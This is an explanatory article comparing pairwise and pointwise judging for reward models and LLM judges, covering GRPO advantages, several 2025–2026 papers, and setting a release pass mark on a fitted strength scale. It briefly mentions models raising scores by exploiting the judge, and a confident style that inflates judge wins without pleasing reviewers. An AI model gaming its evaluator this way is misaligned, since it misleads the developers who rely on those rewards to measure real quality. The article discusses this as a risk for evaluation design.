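This is the Bradley–Terry model with r as the strength. If the preferred answer gets a 2 and the other a 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so training never determines what a 2 means. The added constant can also differ between prompts, so rewards for answers to different questions may not be comparable. Although a reward model scores answers one at a time, it has learned only their order.

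Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human preferences with an AI model's judgments. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the cost of collecting human preferences as the main motive.

Supporters of comparison argue that scores mean little by themselves. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, calls a score such as 8 out of 10 ambiguous without a fixed reference. It argues that preferences fit human intuition better, vary less with the difficulty of the prompt and discourage models from padding their answers. *Writing-RL* (2025) adds that scores separate answers poorly and have relatively high variance. Comparisons are also easier to collect for some tasks. For example, it is easier to choose between two Shakespearean poems about roses and a lake than to give one a mark out of seven.

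The argument about prompt difficulty has less force for GRPO, a common training algorithm, because GRPO judges each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a judge marks a hard prompt harshly, the whole group's scores fall and the effect cancels out. Ties are a more serious problem because if every answer in a group gets an 8, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing about which was better.

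The claim about padding seems to conflict with Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, where wordiness changed far more pairwise comparisons than scores. But *UniCreative* contrasts its pairwise judge with conventional reward models, not with LLM judges that write out a score, so both may be right.

*GOPO* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is. It therefore trains on the rank order of rewards and ignores their size.

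### The case for scores

Supporters of scoring emphasise that it needs fewer calls to the judge and is more consistent. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image and video generation, argues that scoring lets developers generate more outputs per prompt, because comparing every pair would take too many calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a form of comparison that needs fewer calls, in which the judge compares each answer with one randomly chosen "pivot". The table shows the calls needed for eight answers to a prompt, the number that paper uses in training.

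| Source of the reward | Calls per prompt | Calls for a batch of 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 256 |
| Compare each answer with the pivot, in both orders | 14 | 448 |
| Compare every pair, in both orders | 56 | 1,792 |

Using a pivot reduces the number of calls, but an answer's reward then depends partly on which answer happened to be the pivot. *Think Before You Score* makes this objection to all such shortcuts. It uses comparisons to train the reward model and scores to train the image generator.

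Scores can also show whether training is working. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a method that rewards each answer with its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. With ties counted as half a win, these rewards average 50% in every group, however good the model is. An average score can rise as the model improves, but it can also rise because the model has learned to exploit the judge.

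Developers can apply a threshold such as "reject anything below 6" to a single answer with one call to the judge. They can also compare scores from different months if the judge, instructions and prompts haven't changed.

However, GRPO discards most of this absolute information. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 produce the same advantages as scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, about +1.73 for the best answer and −0.58 for each of the others, so the best answer in a bad group is reinforced as strongly as the best answer in a good one. With this algorithm, an absolute standard is more useful for filtering the training data or deciding when to stop training than for the updates.

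### When ratings and rankings disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* had annotators judge the same answers through both separate ratings and pairwise comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated answers from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. People did the same on a smaller sample. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons.

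| Result | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of those disagreements involve a tie in one format, and reversals are much rarer. But even when both formats produced a winner, it was the same one only 62% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66% for people, where chance would give 50%.

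The format may not be the main cause of the disagreement, because people also disagreed with each other when they all used comparisons. They agreed 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side declared a tie as half an agreement. On the same measure, people's ratings agreed with their comparisons 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. A better test would have the same people repeat each format, to show how often they contradict themselves when the format stays the same.

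An example in the paper's main text doesn't fit its claim that density helps an answer more in ratings than in comparisons. The denser answer won the comparison but lost marks for its density when rated alone.

### How the format of the test affects the winner

The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People compared the chosen answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

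When people compared answers directly, Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people rated answers separately, the ratings model produced the larger gain, 5.0 points against 4.3 for the comparisons model. Results were similar with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. The researchers concluded that evaluation favours the reward model trained on feedback in the same format.

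The evidence for this is lopsided. Training on comparisons led by 5.9 points in one test, while training on ratings led by 0.7 in the other, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 instructions. Comparisons may instead have given better training data, and the ratings may have had too many ties to detect the improvement. The comparisons also cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better for the same money.

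A developer can check a result from one format by testing the model in the other. *RARE* (2026) did this with two models that write video scripts, one trained with scoring criteria that changed as it learned and the other with fixed criteria. The first model got higher pointwise scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the two models' scripts on 596 requests, in both orders and without knowing which model wrote which. Both judges also favoured the first model for every type of video. Five doctoral students then compared 60 pairs and gave it a preference score of 70.8% (confidence interval 60.0% to 80.8%).

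### Judges trained for both formats

Developers can also train one judge both to compare answers and to score them individually. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a judge on 22,000 artificial pairs in which one answer was better by design. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer in reply to a distorted version of the instruction. For maths problems, the worse answer was incorrect.

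The pairwise judge reasons in writing before its verdict and gets a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer. In one version, it has to choose correctly whichever answer comes first. Pointwise training splits each pair into two prompts, and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. It gets a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score, so it learns to score without being given correct scores.

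Training improved the judges substantially. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge chose the better answer in both orders on 60.0% of pairs, up from 48.6% for the Llama model it started from. Its RewardBench score rose from 85.4% to 93.3%, but the researchers also used RewardBench to choose between versions of their judges, so that gain may be slightly inflated.

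Which format did better depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. The pairwise judge was more accurate when it saw each pair in one random order. The pointwise judge was more accurate under a stricter rule that counted flipped verdicts and tied scores as failures. For example, a hypothetical pairwise judge might be right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and change its verdict when the order is reversed on 20%. Its accuracy would be 80% in a random order but only 70% under the strict rule. A pointwise judge that gives the better answer a higher score on 75% of pairs would be less accurate than the pairwise judge by the first measure and more accurate by the second.

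A single judge trained on both tasks beat the separately trained judges on both measures. Its scores clustered between 8 and 10 in either format, but the gap between good and bad answers was wider when it scored them together. Averaging its scores over several runs reduced ties.

This training doesn't give the judge an absolute standard, though. The judge receives the same reward for scores of 9 and 8 as for scores of 3 and 2, as long as the better answer gets the higher score. A developer who wants to reject every answer below 6 would still have to find out how good an answer with that score is.

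### Comparing the rewards in training

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a follow-up to *J1* from Meta, gave its maths judge an absolute standard by training it to reproduce a stronger model's labels of answers as correct or incorrect. Rewards from this 32-billion-parameter judge raised a small Qwen model's average on five maths competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%, while the best conventional reward model raised it only to 36.1%. But that reward model had 7 billion parameters, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge raised the average only to 35.7%, so the judge's size and training may matter more than the format.

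The paper's test on open-ended chat comes closer to comparing the formats directly. The Qwen model judged its own answers to 1,000 prompts, scoring them in one version and comparing them in another. The table shows the resulting win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Scores | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| Comparisons | 43.9% | 49.2% |

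Both rewards helped, but the one based on comparisons helped more. AlpacaEval also uses comparisons, though, which could favour a model trained on them if the pattern in *Peering Through Preferences* is real. A lead of three or four points on 805 instructions could also be partly chance.

Pairwise judges aren't always more accurate. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a pairwise judge of Chinese writing was less accurate than the researchers' conventional reward model. They attributed this to the pairwise judge's much smaller training set. A computing bottleneck had also forced them to stop its training early.

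### Adding a standard to comparisons

Including reference answers of known quality can connect comparisons to a standard. *Writing-RL* rewards a model for beating a high-quality reference, and always puts the model's answer second to give it a slight disadvantage. This works only if the judge favours the first answer, and the position a judge favours can change from task to task.

Comparing an answer with a single reference shows only whether it is better or worse than that reference. If people have labelled three references as unacceptable, borderline and good, an answer that beats the first two but loses to the third is probably acceptable. Judging an answer against all three in both orders takes six calls, and someone has to prepare references for every prompt. The method therefore suits a fixed benchmark better than live monitoring, where the prompts are new.

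Another option is to let the judge reply that both answers are bad. This catches cases that an ordinary comparison hides, but the rate of such replies isn't a failure rate for either model, because even a dangerous answer isn't counted when the other answer is good. If one model fails on 30% of prompts and the other on 20%, both fail on 6% when the failures are independent, and on 20% when the second model fails only where the first does.

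The judge must also decide for itself what counts as bad, so this option brings back the problem of severity. Asking separately whether each answer is acceptable would give more information, though a poor answer may look acceptable beside a terrible one.

These replies can still help place a standard on the fitted scale if a developer treats the standard as an extra competitor in the Bradley–Terry model. "Both bad" then counts as a loss to the standard for each answer. If the judge picks a winner and doesn't call both bad, the winner has beaten the standard, but the loser's result against it is unknown.

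### A pass mark on a fitted scale

If people have already labeled some models' answers as acceptable or not, a developer can set a pass mark without a special reply. Suppose a company wants to release a customer-service model only if people would accept at least 80% of its answers. For each of four older models, it has a strength fitted from a judge's comparisons and an acceptance rate from human reviewers.

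| Older model | Strength | Answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 10% |
| B | 0 | 32% |
| C | 1 | 68% |
| D | 2 | 90% |

A logistic curve fits these figures closely:

acceptance rate = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5(strength − 0.5))

The 0.5 is the strength at which people accept half of the answers, and the 1.5 describes how quickly acceptance rises. Setting the rate to 80% gives a pass mark of:

0.5 + ln(0.8/0.2)/1.5 ≈ 1.42

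The new model beats C on 70% of 200 prompts, which puts it 0.85 above C, at 1.85. The curve predicts that people would accept 88% of its answers. The 95% confidence interval for its strength is 1.54 to 2.15, which gives a predicted rate between 83% and 92%, so the model passes. The true uncertainty is larger, because the company also estimated the curve and the older models' strengths from samples.

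The calculation assumes that the judge, the prompts and the reviewers' standard stay the same, and that strength and acceptability are related in the same way for the new model as for the old ones. Suppose the new model has a confident style that adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning but makes no difference to the reviewers. It would pass the test, but its strength without that bonus is 1.35, so reviewers would accept only 78% of its answers, which is below the standard.

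The full model from Maia Polo and colleagues can correct for some of this. It uses human labels to estimate how far features such as length or tone shift the judge's hidden score away from the human one. They warn against simply removing the effect of such a feature, because people may value the feature too.

An acceptance rate is an average, so even a correct one can't rule out rare but serious failures. If one answer in 500 is dangerous, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 200 prompts will produce no dangerous answers. The company would need a separate test for dangerous answers, with its own threshold. It should also have people review a sample of the new model's answers before release, since the curve describes only the older models.
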